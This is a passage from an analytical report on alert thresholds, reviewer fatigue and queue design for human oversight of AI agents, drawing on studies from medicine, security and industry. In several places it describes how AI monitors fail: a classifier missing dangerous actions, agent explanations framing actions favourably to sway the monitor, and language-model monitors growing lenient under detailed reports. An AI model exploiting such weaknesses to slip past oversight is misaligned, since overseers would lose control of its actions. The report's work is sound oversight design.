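$$18\,q_L > 14\,q_S \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{q_L}{q_S} > \frac{14}{18} \approx 0.78$$

The monitor flags more of the problems in the lenient queue, but a reviewer who catches 90% of the problems in the strict queue has to catch at least 70% in the lenient one. Otherwise, the reviewer catches fewer problems in total.

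This condition ignores the cost of reviewing. To include it, let $u$ be the share of false alerts that the reviewer wrongly refuses and $k$ the cost of reviewing one alert. The total cost is then

$$K = C_M\,Nb\,(1-hq) + C_F\,N(1-b)f\,u + kV$$

The three terms are the harm that gets through, the harmless work the reviewer blocks, and the reviewer's time. If the catch rate is 90% at both settings, the lenient setting stops 3.6 more harmful actions a day but requires 184 more reviews, about 51 for each extra harmful action stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage those actions would have done.

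A reviewer's catch rate can fall below the 78% condition without any fatigue. Suppose a reviewer has a $d'$ of 2, knows what share of the queue is true, and uses the best criterion for that share, according to the formula given earlier for rare problems. The results depend on how bad the reviewer considers a miss:

| | Strict: catch rate | Strict: harmful actions stopped | Lenient: catch rate | Lenient: harmful actions stopped |
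|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss is as bad as a false alarm | 79% | 11.1 | 42% | 7.6 |
| A miss is ten times as bad | 98% | 13.7 | 83% | 14.9 |

In the first row, the reviewer sees more harmful actions under the lenient setting but stops fewer of them, because most of the alerts are false and the reviewer sensibly demands more evidence. In the second row, the lenient setting is better. The right threshold for the same monitor can therefore depend on what the company tells reviewers about how serious a mistake is, or on what they conclude from being blamed for one.

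Real reviewers may adjust less than this. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) cites earlier research suggesting that people shift their criterion toward an automated aid's verdict, but by less than they should. If reviewers also adjust too little to the share of true alerts, the two settings would differ less than in the table.

### A reviewer with four hours

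At three minutes an alert, the lenient queue takes about 11 hours and the strict one takes an hour and 42 minutes. A reviewer with four hours can read 80 alerts. If she picks 80 at random from the lenient queue, she sees six or seven of its 18 harmful actions. With the strict threshold, she sees all 14 that the monitor flagged and has more than two hours left. She would need eight and a half hours to find 14 by reading the lenient queue at random.

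The result reverses if she reads the lenient queue in order of the monitor's suspicion scores. The 34 alerts in the strict queue are also the 34 highest-scoring alerts in the lenient one, so she starts with the same 14 harmful actions. She then has time for 46 more alerts, which contain about two more harmful actions if the scores follow the two bell curves assumed earlier, for a total of 16.

With a ranked queue, the threshold matters less because the reviewer stops when she runs out of time. The longer queue could still do harm if the later alerts changed how she judged the earlier ones. About 20% of the 80 alerts she reads in the longer queue are true, compared with 41% in the strict queue. After a few weeks, she might demand more evidence for every alert, including the first of the day.

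Ranking also requires alerts that can wait for review. An approval prompt stops the agent until the developer answers, and the developer can't know whether a more dangerous prompt will follow in ten minutes. So the threshold for sending a prompt is the main control over how much the developer has to read.

If the monitor is a language model, its threshold may also shift without anyone changing it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five models to accept or reject recommendations and varied the level of detail in the accompanying account of the work. Evidence of any error was always visible, and the models caught nearly every error. But as the account grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Two of the five models barely changed. If a company's agents began to write longer reports, a susceptible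 monitor could send its reviewers many more false alerts. The company would then have to recalculate the best threshold using the new false-alarm rate.

### When users respond less to false alarms

The calculations so far treat the catch rate as measurable at each setting. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) instead assumes a formula for how people respond to severe weather warnings and uses it to work out the best threshold.

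In the standard theory, someone who can avoid a loss $L$ by paying $C$ should act whenever the probability of the loss exceeds $C/L$. Roulston and Smith apply this to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 by answering an alarm, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the ratio is 60/600, or 0.1. The boy should then cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, but this policy works only if the villagers keep coming even though as many as 90% of his alarms might be false.

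To allow for villagers who don't, Roulston and Smith added a compliance rate $q$, here meaning the chance that people act on a warning. In their simplest case, the forecast probabilities are accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If forecasters warn whenever the probability exceeds $p_w$, and $c = C/L$, the average cost as a share of $L$ is

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2} + q\,c\,(1-p_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,q\,(1-p_w^2)$$

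The first term is the loss if nobody ever acts, the second is the cost of protection, and the third is the loss that people avoid. If compliance doesn't depend on the threshold, $J$ is lowest at $p_w = c$, as in the standard theory. Now suppose that compliance equals the threshold ($q = p_w$), so that people respond more when warnings are rarer and more often right. If acting costs almost nothing, then

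$$J \approx \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_w - p_w^3)$$

and the best threshold is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 58%. The standard theory would put it close to zero, where in this model everyone would ignore the warnings. At 58%, only about 21% of warnings are false, but people still act on just 58% of them and avoid about 38% of the total loss. The UK's Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify such a high figure.

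They then varied how intolerant users are of false alarms, using $q = p_w^{\lambda}$. When $\lambda$ is zero, everyone complies with every warning, and higher values mean less tolerance. Adjusting the threshold saved the most when users were mildly intolerant. For instance, when acting costs 1% of the possible loss and $\lambda$ is 0.2, raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% increases compliance from 40% to 79% and more than halves the average cost. Very intolerant users respond only to near-certain warnings. If the event is also rare, forecasters can seldom issue such warnings, and adjusting the threshold saves less than 5%.

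The last result may be less discouraging for AI oversight, where harmful actions are rare, than it sounds, because it depends on how often the forecaster is confident. Roulston and Smith assumed that, for rare events, the frequency of forecasts falls exponentially as the forecast probability rises. If the average forecast were 0.2%, the base rate in the example of 10,000 actions, practically no forecasts would exceed 10%. But 41% of the strict monitor's alerts are true, so it is confident far more often than this assumption allows, and its designer might gain more from a higher threshold.

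Roulston and Smith acknowledge that the link between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood. They add that it may depend on recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold would change over time. In the chemical plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, participants' responses also depended on workload and on whether they could check an alarm, so no single value of $\lambda$ would describe them.

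### When reliability falls with the number of reviews

In Roulston and Smith's model, people respond less because warnings are often wrong. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the effect of volume instead. A guard (a monitor that scores each action by an AI agent for risk) lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a person. The person's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends only on the number of actions already reviewed, $\ell$:

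$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\,\ell - C)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Accuracy then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays at that level afterwards.

Turan applied this curve to 125 coding actions that a language model had scored for risk, and varied the share that the guard sent to the reviewer:

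| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every level of reviewer capacity, sending the reviewer every action let more danger through than sending about two-thirds of them. Dangerous actions run without review when the guard sends too few, but a reviewer who sees too many gets tired and lets dangerous ones through.

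Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. Fresh reviewers also make mistakes, so the true figures would probably be worse. The test actions are unusual too, since Turan labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous. Of those, 52 only needed a person's approval, so a careful reviewer might have been right to allow some of them. Even a perfect guard that sent only those 83 would overload a reviewer with a capacity of 25, and about 37% of the dangerous actions would still get through.

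The result also depends on how quickly reviewers tire. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the sequence, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees everything misses about 52% of them, close to Turan's 57%. If the reviewer tires at a quarter of the rate Turan assumes, they miss about 20%. Sending fewer actions then helps only if the guard is good at picking out the dangerous ones. Suppose the guard sends 80 of the 125 actions, the 64% in the table. At Turan's rate of fatigue, this stops more dangerous actions than sending everything if the 80 include at least 63 of the 83 dangerous ones. At a quarter of that rate, the 80 have to include at least 74. A guard that chose at random would include about 53.

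If the guard is no better than chance, sending every action to the reviewer is always best in this model, because even an exhausted reviewer stops 20% of the dangerous actions, while all those the guard doesn't send will run. A company with a poor guard would gain more from improving it or adding reviewers than from shortening the queue.

In Turan's model, sending more actions for review does harm only because harmless actions arrive before dangerous ones and use up the reviewer's capacity. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding lower-risk ones at the end would never reduce the number of dangerous actions stopped. The argument for a strict threshold is therefore strongest for approval prompts and weakest for a log that the reviewer can sort by risk.

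If one person with a capacity of 25 reviews the day's alerts from the 10,000 agent actions in random order, the same curve implies that they would stop about 13.6 harmful actions in the strict queue and 6.5 in the lenient one. At a quarter of the fatigue rate, the figures are 13.9 and 10.5, so the strict threshold is still better. The lenient one would be better only if the reviewer lost less than about 0.26 percentage points of reliability per review, roughly an eighth of the rate Turan assumed. Rest breaks, which the model leaves out, would favour the lenient queue. Anthropic's testers got worse over a session by more than the 78% condition allows, but they also started far below the perfect reliability that Turan assumes for a fresh reviewer.

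### Assigning alerts to people with limited time

A company with several reviewers has to decide how many alerts to send and who sees each one. One family of methods, called *learning to defer*, estimates for each case whether a model or a person is more likely to be right, and assigns the case accordingly. Basic versions don't limit workload, so a reviewer who is better than everyone else would get every case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that this reviewer should ideally get only the hardest cases, where colleagues are most likely to make mistakes.

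Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built DeCCaF, a method that works within such limits. One model estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent. Another estimates the probability that each analyst would judge that case correctly. A solver then distributes a batch of cases, such as a day's alerts, to get as many correct decisions as possible without exceeding any analyst's capacity. Both models give more weight to the costlier kind of mistake.

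For each past case, DeCCaF needs the details the analyst saw, the correct answer, the cost of getting it wrong, and one named analyst's decision. Earlier methods generally needed every analyst's decision on every case, which few companies have. Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on simulated bank account applications, with nine simulated analysts and about 2,900 past decisions for each. It reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. But in one of the six scenarios, it did no better than assigning cases at random. In that scenario, a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm, and the model's predictions of which decisions analysts would get right were worse than guessing. Oversight of agents may well resemble that scenario, since the worst misses do far more harm than a needless refusal.

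DeCCaF treats capacity as a fixed limit and assumes that an analyst's last case of the day gets the same attention as the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system, FALCON, counts the cases a person has handled and uses that count to decide whether to send the next one. It might send a hard case to a fresh reviewer but leave a similar one to the model an hour later. The simulated reviewers warm up before they tire. In one example curve, applied to a session of 100 cases, accuracy rises from 90% to nearly 100% over the first five cases, falls to 85% by about the 38th, and levels off near 70%.

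FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods on four sets of images, whatever share of cases the reviewer handled. It doesn't need a fatigue curve for each reviewer, because Zhang and colleagues trained it on many curves with different parameters, but it needs a large set of cases with known answers. The tests used simulated reviewers, which made them easier than real work. The simulated reviewers' accuracy depends on how many images they have seen but not on how difficult each image is, so a case that is hard for the model is no harder than usual for them. Every case tires them equally, and they never recover during a session.

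Neither DeCCaF nor FALCON directly determines how many alerts to send. Alves and colleagues fixed the alert threshold before DeCCaF distributed the cases, and FALCON works within limits that the designer sets on the share of cases a person handles. A designer could run FALCON at several limits and choose the one with the best results, but FALCON counts every mistake equally. In the example where 0.2% of actions are harmful, a system that approved everything would be 99.8% accurate, so the scoring would have to give missed harmful actions much more weight than false alarms.

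Companies that supervise agents may also lack the correct answers that both methods need. If a reviewer blocks a command, the company may never find out whether it would have done damage. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* identifies such missing outcomes as a problem that learning to defer can't handle.

Assigning cases by skill also makes reviewers hard to compare, because the best ones get the hardest cases and may seem to perform worse. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving each reviewer some randomly chosen cases. The company could use these to compare reviewers fairly and to detect when a reviewer's accuracy had changed and the system needed retraining.

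## How alert queues and dashboards are designed

Designers of alert queues can change how many alerts arrive, what share of them deserve action, or how long each one takes to check. Researchers have rarely tested whether these changes reduce the harm that reviewers fail to prevent. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dutch intensive care units, where patients received fewer dangerous drug combinations after the software began warning only about interactions that experts considered relevant. However, the trial changed several things besides the number of alerts.

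| Measure | Number of alerts | Share that deserve action | Time to check each alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Falls | Usually rises | No change |
| Grouping related actions | Falls | Rises or falls | Rises |
| Ranking by risk | No change | Higher at the top of the queue | No change |
| Severity tiers | Fewer interruptions, same total | Higher among interruptions | No change |
| Graded confidence | No change | No change | May fall |
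| Evidence beside the alert | No change | No change | Usually falls |
| Planted test cases | Rises slightly | Rises slightly | No change |
| Rotation and breaks | Fewer in a row for each person | No change | May rise after a handover |
| Automated reviewer | Falls | Rises if the reviewer is accurate | May rise, because harder cases remain |

### The intensive care trial

Intensive care patients take many drugs at once, and prescribing software warns doctors when two of them may interact. Many of these warnings are of little use in intensive care, where staff already monitor patients continuously. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, doctors there override about 90% of interaction warnings, and about 84% of the overrides seem appropriate. This means doctors override about 14 in every 100 warnings when they probably shouldn't.

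Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues planned a trial of more selective drug interaction alerts, described in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (2019). A panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists first decided which interactions were relevant. An interaction counted as relevant if doctors should always avoid the combination or if it called for monitoring beyond what every patient gets. The panel judged that 40% of the interactions it assessed were irrelevant in intensive care (Bakker, *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care*, 2023), and the researchers then switched off the alerts for those interactions.

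Nine units took part in a *stepped-wedge* trial, in which all units start under the old arrangement and switch to the new one at different times, in random order. The protocol had one unit switch each month. The researchers preferred this to a permanent control group because five units already used drug-interaction alerts, and the researchers thought removing them would be unethical. Doctors knew when their unit had switched.

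Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in 2024 as *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*. They analysed 9,887 patients admitted over one year. On average, patients received 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations under the old arrangement and 26.2 under the new one, a fall of 26%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between units and patients, the fall was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%), or about four fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 administrations. Staff also monitored more of the remaining combinations appropriately, and patients left intensive care sooner.

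This is good evidence that tailored alerts work better than what these units had before. It is weaker evidence that removing alerts helps, because four of the nine units had no drug-interaction alerts to remove. In those units the trial added alerts, and doctors may have avoided dangerous combinations because the software now warned about them. The 12% figure combines these four units with the five that already had alerts. Each unit also received training and two reports comparing its drug interactions with those of other units.

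The main outcome counted only the combinations on the experts' list, so it would not show whether doctors began to prescribe more of the combinations that no longer triggered an alert. The shorter stays are some evidence against serious harm from the missing alerts, but they don't rule it out.

Few trials of alerts are this rigorous. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, of which 13 were randomised trials. Only two of the 13 concealed upcoming group assignments from the people enrolling participants. Only 12 of the 56 before-and-after studies accounted for seasonal changes.

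A later randomised trial, *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, only removed alarms. It covered 18 hospital wards that used alarms to warn staff when a patient at risk of falling got up. The wards moved at random times either to fewer alarms (in use on less than 3% of occupied bed days) or to none, and the main outcome was the rate of falls. Results from the wards with no alarms can show whether the alarms had been preventing falls, but not whether people pay more attention to alerts when there are fewer of them. Only the wards that kept some alarms can help answer that second question, and nurses there would probably keep the alarms for the patients most likely to fall, so the remaining alarms would be more relevant as well as fewer.

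### Duplicates and grouped decisions

Removing exact duplicates is the safest way to shorten a queue, as long as one copy remains and shows how often the alert has recurred. In the industry survey that Erbacher quotes, 64% of alerts were redundant, so the reduction can be large. The main risk is merging a new problem with an old one, for example when an alert returns after somebody has fixed its cause.

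Dealing with whatever keeps producing the alert can be better still. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes an "alarm advisor", which displays a notice when nurses have repeatedly silenced the same kind of alarm for one patient. The nurse then decides whether to change the alarm limits. More than half of the nurses in the original study viewed it favourably, though that doesn't show that patients were safer. Similarly, when a developer has approved the same kind of prompt 20 times, a coding tool could display the 20 commands and suggest a narrow rule that would cover them.

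Grouping related actions into one decision can make a queue look less relevant even when the underlying alerts are the same. Suppose the 200 false alerts in the lenient queue come from 100 sessions, and the 18 true ones come from four others. If the reviewer judges whole sessions, the queue shrinks from 218 items to 104, and the share of items containing real problems falls from 8% to 4%. Relevance stays the same only if true and false alerts cluster to the same degree.

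Grouping actions gives the reviewer context, because a command that looks harmless alone may be alarming when it follows three others. But each decision then covers more actions, so a single approval can let through one harmful action among a dozen harmless ones. This matters more for approval prompts than for flagged logs, where the actions have already happened. Users reject far more plans than individual commands, but plans differ from commands in too many ways to attribute this to grouping.

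Few studies have tested alert grouping with real reviewers. Ndichu and colleagues found 30 studies of methods that link related security alerts, and most of those they examined in detail used public benchmarks or simulated attacks. They recommend comparing any such method with a simple grouping rule, because a complex model may add little.

### Ranking, tiers and confidence

Ranking helps a reviewer who can't review every alert, as long as more relevant alerts score higher. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, tested this with alerts about unusual treatment of heart surgery patients. Their software learned from past cases how likely doctors were to order a given drug or test for a patient in a given condition, then scored each decision by how unlikely it was. A panel of 15 critical care experts assessed 222 alerts. The share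 judged true ranged from 25% to 66% across groups of alerts and was highest for the strongest outliers.

The software also raised an alert only if a decision looked unusual on two consecutive days, and it used the lower of the two scores. This removes alerts about situations that soon resolve themselves, but it delays the remaining alerts. That delay is acceptable when someone is reviewing finished logs, but not when an agent is waiting for a developer to respond.

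Ndichu and colleagues recommend judging a ranking only on the top alerts that an analyst has time to handle in a day. An analyst who reads 80 alerts a day does not benefit from the 500th being ranked correctly. The researchers also recommend comparing the ranking with a plain sort by severity.

Alerts about AI agents' actions should be ranked by expected damage, which is the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. An action with a 2% chance of causing $100,000 of damage has an expected damage of $2,000. It should rank above an action with a 60% chance of causing $500 of damage, which has an expected damage of $300, even though the second action is far more likely to be a true alert. A queue ranked by expected damage will therefore have a lower share of true alerts at the top than one ranked by probability.

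Severity tiers are a cruder form of ranking, in which only the top tier interrupts people. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US government patient safety programme, recommends using tiers, removing inconsequential alerts and tailoring the rest to the patient, but notes that there is no consensus on the best approach. A programme in the US veterans' health system applied these principles and trained doctors to manage alerts, but it reduced the number of alerts only slightly.

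Sorting alerts into severity tiers can also lead people to ignore the lower ones. Ndichu and colleagues list skimming by severity among the habits that overloaded analysts develop, and warn that sophisticated attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. If a monitor rates a new kind of problem too low, all the alerts about it will go into a tier that people may be ignoring.

A monitor can also display the estimated probability that an alert is true instead of only raising an alarm. This is useful if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 30% of the alerts marked "30% likely" turn out to be true. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose a display with a calibrated probability, a label for uncertainty and a recommendation to escalate any alert above 9%, which is the right cut-off when missing an attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. In their simulation, errors did far less harm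 with this display than with one that showed uncalibrated scores.

The comparison depends heavily on its assumptions about analysts. The simulated analysts who saw uncalibrated scores escalated only alerts above 70%, so they were bound to miss more attacks. An additional safety rule escalates uncertain alerts, those with a probability between 45% and 55%, even when they fall below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 9%, these alerts are already escalated, so the rule has no effect.

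Alerts with more levels don't always help people. In the cockpit experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, pilots did no better with a three-level alert than with a two-level one.

### Evidence beside the alert

Better evidence helped people in Manzey's chemical plant study, where they could check alarms, and in Hossain's experiment, where they saw fuller prompts. Designers can make either change without making the monitor more accurate or the queue shorter.

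However, more evidence can make a classifier perform worse. Anthropic tested what information its auto mode classifier should have when judging an action. The classifier did worse when it was also given the agent's messages and tool outputs than when it was given only the user's messages and the agent's actions. When it was given only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic suspects that a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent more opportunity to present its action favourably.

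Those tests involved a model, and people may respond differently, but an agent's explanation could also mislead a tired developer. A sensible prompt would therefore show the user's request and the exact action first, keep the agent's explanation separate, and show what the action would do. Anthropic's classifier is instructed to look through wrappers, so if an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. Showing those contents would also improve the setup-script prompts that Zhong and colleagues describe.

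### Test cases and breaks

Planted test cases let a company measure its reviewers' catch rate, and they also serve as training if reviewers get feedback on them. Bursts of common targets with feedback helped the searchers in Wolfe's experiments but also led to more false alarms, and feedback may have helped the people Dissanayake and colleagues studied. Neither study followed people answering approval prompts over weeks, so it isn't clear how long the benefit would last.

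Test cases are probably most valuable for problems that reviewers rarely see, such as leaked access tokens. The software should tell reviewers that a case was a test immediately after they decide on it. If there are too many test cases, reviewers might learn that most alarming prompts are tests and treat a real one as a test too.

Rotation and breaks reduce the number of alerts that one person handles in a row. The vigilance decrement and the decline among Anthropic's testers are reasonable grounds for frequent rotation and breaks. Short breaks may be less effective against habituation, since attention to security warnings only partly recovered overnight. Varying how alerts look may reduce habituation more.

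After each rotation, the new reviewer also has to find out what the user asked for and what the agent has already done, which takes time and may cause mistakes. Rotation is therefore more practical for a team that reads flagged logs than for a developer who supervises her own agent.

### An automated reviewer that passes on some cases

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier makes most of the decisions and involves a person only after repeated blocks. If nobody is there to ask, the session ends. The classifier wrongly blocks only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so it would take about 5,000 such actions for wrongful blocks alone to reach the limit of twenty. The agent could reach the limit sooner if it kept retrying one harmless step that had been blocked. The few alerts that reach a person should therefore be much more relevant than ordinary approval prompts.

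But a person may hear about a misbehaving agent too late. At the 17% miss rate from Anthropic's small test set, an agent that attempts three dangerous actions has a 43% chance of completing at least one if the classifier's mistakes are independent, and a 17% chance if the classifier either catches all three or misses all three.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this through the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

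The user could settle such a question in seconds. This suggests that the system should instead ask the user whenever an action is dangerous and their consent is doubtful, even if the classifier hasn't blocked anything yet. Users would get more prompts than they do now, but those prompts would concern information that users have and the classifier lacks. The prompts would still need to be clear, since people in Yan's experiment were no better at refusing overreach when an automated review had shortened their queue.

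### Alarm limits in industry

Control rooms have had numerical limits on alarms for decades. An explosion at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994 did much to prompt them, because two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before it. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body, published its guide EEMUA 191 in 1999. It rates the average number of alarms per operator in normal running roughly as follows:

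| Average rate | Assessment |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Fewer than one every ten minutes | Very likely acceptable |

The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 both treat about 150 alarms a day as acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a flood, which should occur less than about 1% of the time. The standards also recommend that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

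Over an eight-hour day, the lenient queue of 218 alerts averages one every 2.2 minutes, close to the rate that EEMUA 191 describes as too demanding. The strict queue of 34 averages one every 14 minutes, well within the guideline's limits.

This comparison is only a rough guide, because the limits came mainly from surveys of working plants and the judgement of experienced engineers and operators. Experiments did not establish them as the point at which operators begin to miss problems.

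The standards also define an alarm as something that requires a timely response. Before adding one, engineers are supposed to write down its likely cause, what will happen if nobody acts, and what the operator should do. The limits therefore assume that nearly every alarm deserves action and that the operator already knows which action to take. By contrast, a person who receives 150 alerts a day about an AI agent, 8% of them true, has to work out whether anything is wrong, which might take five seconds for one command and half an hour for another.

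A limit on working time would transfer better, such as four hours, which is enough for 80 three-minute alerts. A separate limit for floods also seems useful, because a developer running ten agents at once may get no prompts for an hour and then six in a minute.

### What suppression costs

Removing alerts also removes some true ones. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes a machine-learning system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel that produced almost 100 times fewer drug alerts than the hospital's older, rule-based software. The alerts were five times as likely to be clinically relevant. If both figures are right, the number of relevant alerts fell about twentyfold. Perhaps most of the old relevant alerts were repeats or too minor to matter. The hospital would need to examine the alerts that disappeared to find out.

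The new alerts also led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. If that figure is per alert, doctors made about 92% fewer changes in total. If it refers to all changes, the new system is impressive. A company that replaces its monitor should therefore report both the share of alerts that lead to changes and the total number of changes.

Large cuts in the number of alerts can also leave most of the remaining ones irrelevant. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* cites a US study in which adjusting the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by 15% reduced non-actionable alarms by 43%, reportedly without compromising patients' safety. In the intensive care unit that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, 13% of alarms about patients' conditions were actionable. The same cut there would raise that share to only about 21%, even if it removed no actionable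 alarms.

Other problems appear only years later. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) examines nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. When a rule produces too many false alarms, an editor can add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising alerts in a particular situation. For example, one rule looks for programs that read the part of Windows memory where passwords are held. In 2021 an editor inserted a single line that added one more Windows program to the rule's exclusions.

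Editors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exclusions remain in force after three years. Adding an exclusion solves a problem for whoever is dealing with the noise, but nobody has the job of removing it later. Removing it would require finding out why it was there and whether anything now depends on it.

A long-lasting exclusion may still be justified, since the harmless program that caused the false alarms may still be in use. More worryingly, exclusions lasted about as long as others even when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular attack technique. If editors reviewed exclusions according to risk, we would expect them to remove these exclusions sooner.

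The danger also depends on whether an attacker can exploit the exclusion. Of the exclusions based on a file's name or location, 64% would apply to any program with the right filename. Another 33% would require an attacker to have special privileges already. The study doesn't show how many attacks these gaps concealed. About 17% of the changes that the researchers' automatic method identified as new exclusions weren't, and companies adapt the public rules to their own networks.

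Permission rules for AI agents can accumulate in the same way. A developer who gets rid of one annoying prompt by allowing all Python commands has also allowed a Python script that deletes files. When a user turns on auto mode, Claude Code drops broad rules like this one and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Another simple safeguard would be to give every exclusion an expiry date. A tool could also count the actions each rule allows and show the user a few of them before renewing the rule.

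Companies sometimes have the opposite incentive and keep alerts that they should remove. PSNet notes that makers of medical software have been reluctant to delete warnings because they fear being held liable if a patient is harmed without one. Doctors, rather than the makers, then have to deal with the useless warnings.

Suppressing alerts may also deprive reviewers of practice at recognising normal activity and spotting rare problems. If an automated reviewer settles all the easy cases, the human reviewer gets only a few difficult ones and has little chance to learn from the rest. Adding some ordinary cases and test cases to the queue could help, though reviewing them would take up part of the time saved.

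### What a dashboard should report

Software can easily count alerts, approvals and response times, but these numbers don't show whether reviewers stop harmful actions. They can also conceal different problems behind one total. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, recommend that nurse managers measure time, mental effort, software alerts and equipment alarms separately, because each calls for a different response. The same applies to AI oversight, where a useful dashboard would include these measures:

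| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on harmful test cases, by kind of problem | Whether reviewers stop harm | Test cases may be easier than real problems |
| Refusals of harmless test cases | Whether reviewers refuse too readily | The cases may be too obvious to refuse |
| Spread of time per alert | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the alert | Experts can be fast and right |
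| Backlog and age of the oldest alert | Overload | It stays short if people approve without reading |
| Share and number of alerts that led to action | Relevance | The share falls as agents become safer |
| Problems in a random sample of unflagged items | What the monitor misses | Small samples will usually find nothing |
| Exclusions in force, with their age and the actions they let through | Gaps that nobody has reviewed | A long list may be justified |

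The most important measures are often imprecise because they rest on few cases. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 test cases, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Differences between two reviewers over one month would therefore mostly be due to chance. Combining results across a team, or across several months for one reviewer, makes more sense.

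Sampling the unflagged items is harder still. The lenient monitor leaves two harmful actions among about 9,782 unflagged ones, so a person who reads 100 of them at random each day would find one about every seven weeks. If a random sample of $n$ items contains no problems, the true rate could be as high as about $3/n$ (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A clean sample of 300 therefore shows only that fewer than about 1% of unflagged items are harmful, and showing that the rate is below one in 5,000 would take a clean sample of about 15,000. Reviewers can find more harmful items by concentrating on those just below the alert threshold, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling when they calculate the overall rate.

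The dashboard should also show how many true alerts a filter has removed from the queue. Without that number, a claim that the filter removes 80% of alerts means little. Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring how much a filter shortens the queue at a fixed rate of missed attacks, and testing it on data more recent than its training data to see whether it gets worse over time.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

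Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include many of those used to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

The system must enable its overseers to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, organisations using high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

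Article 14 doesn't limit how many alerts a person may receive, how many may be false or how little time each decision may take. A system that sent one person 1,000 alerts a day could have every function the article lists. A regulator could argue that nobody can oversee such a system "effectively", but the Act gives no figure to support this. The passage on automation bias comes closest to addressing alert load, but a reviewer who fully understands automation bias can still miss a harmful action after approving 50 harmless ones.

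Technical standards could set more specific requirements. European standards bodies have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight, and it could require companies to measure reviewers' workload or catch rate even if it set no universal limit.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent usually belongs to neither group, so Article 14 won't cover most of the approval prompts that developers answer.
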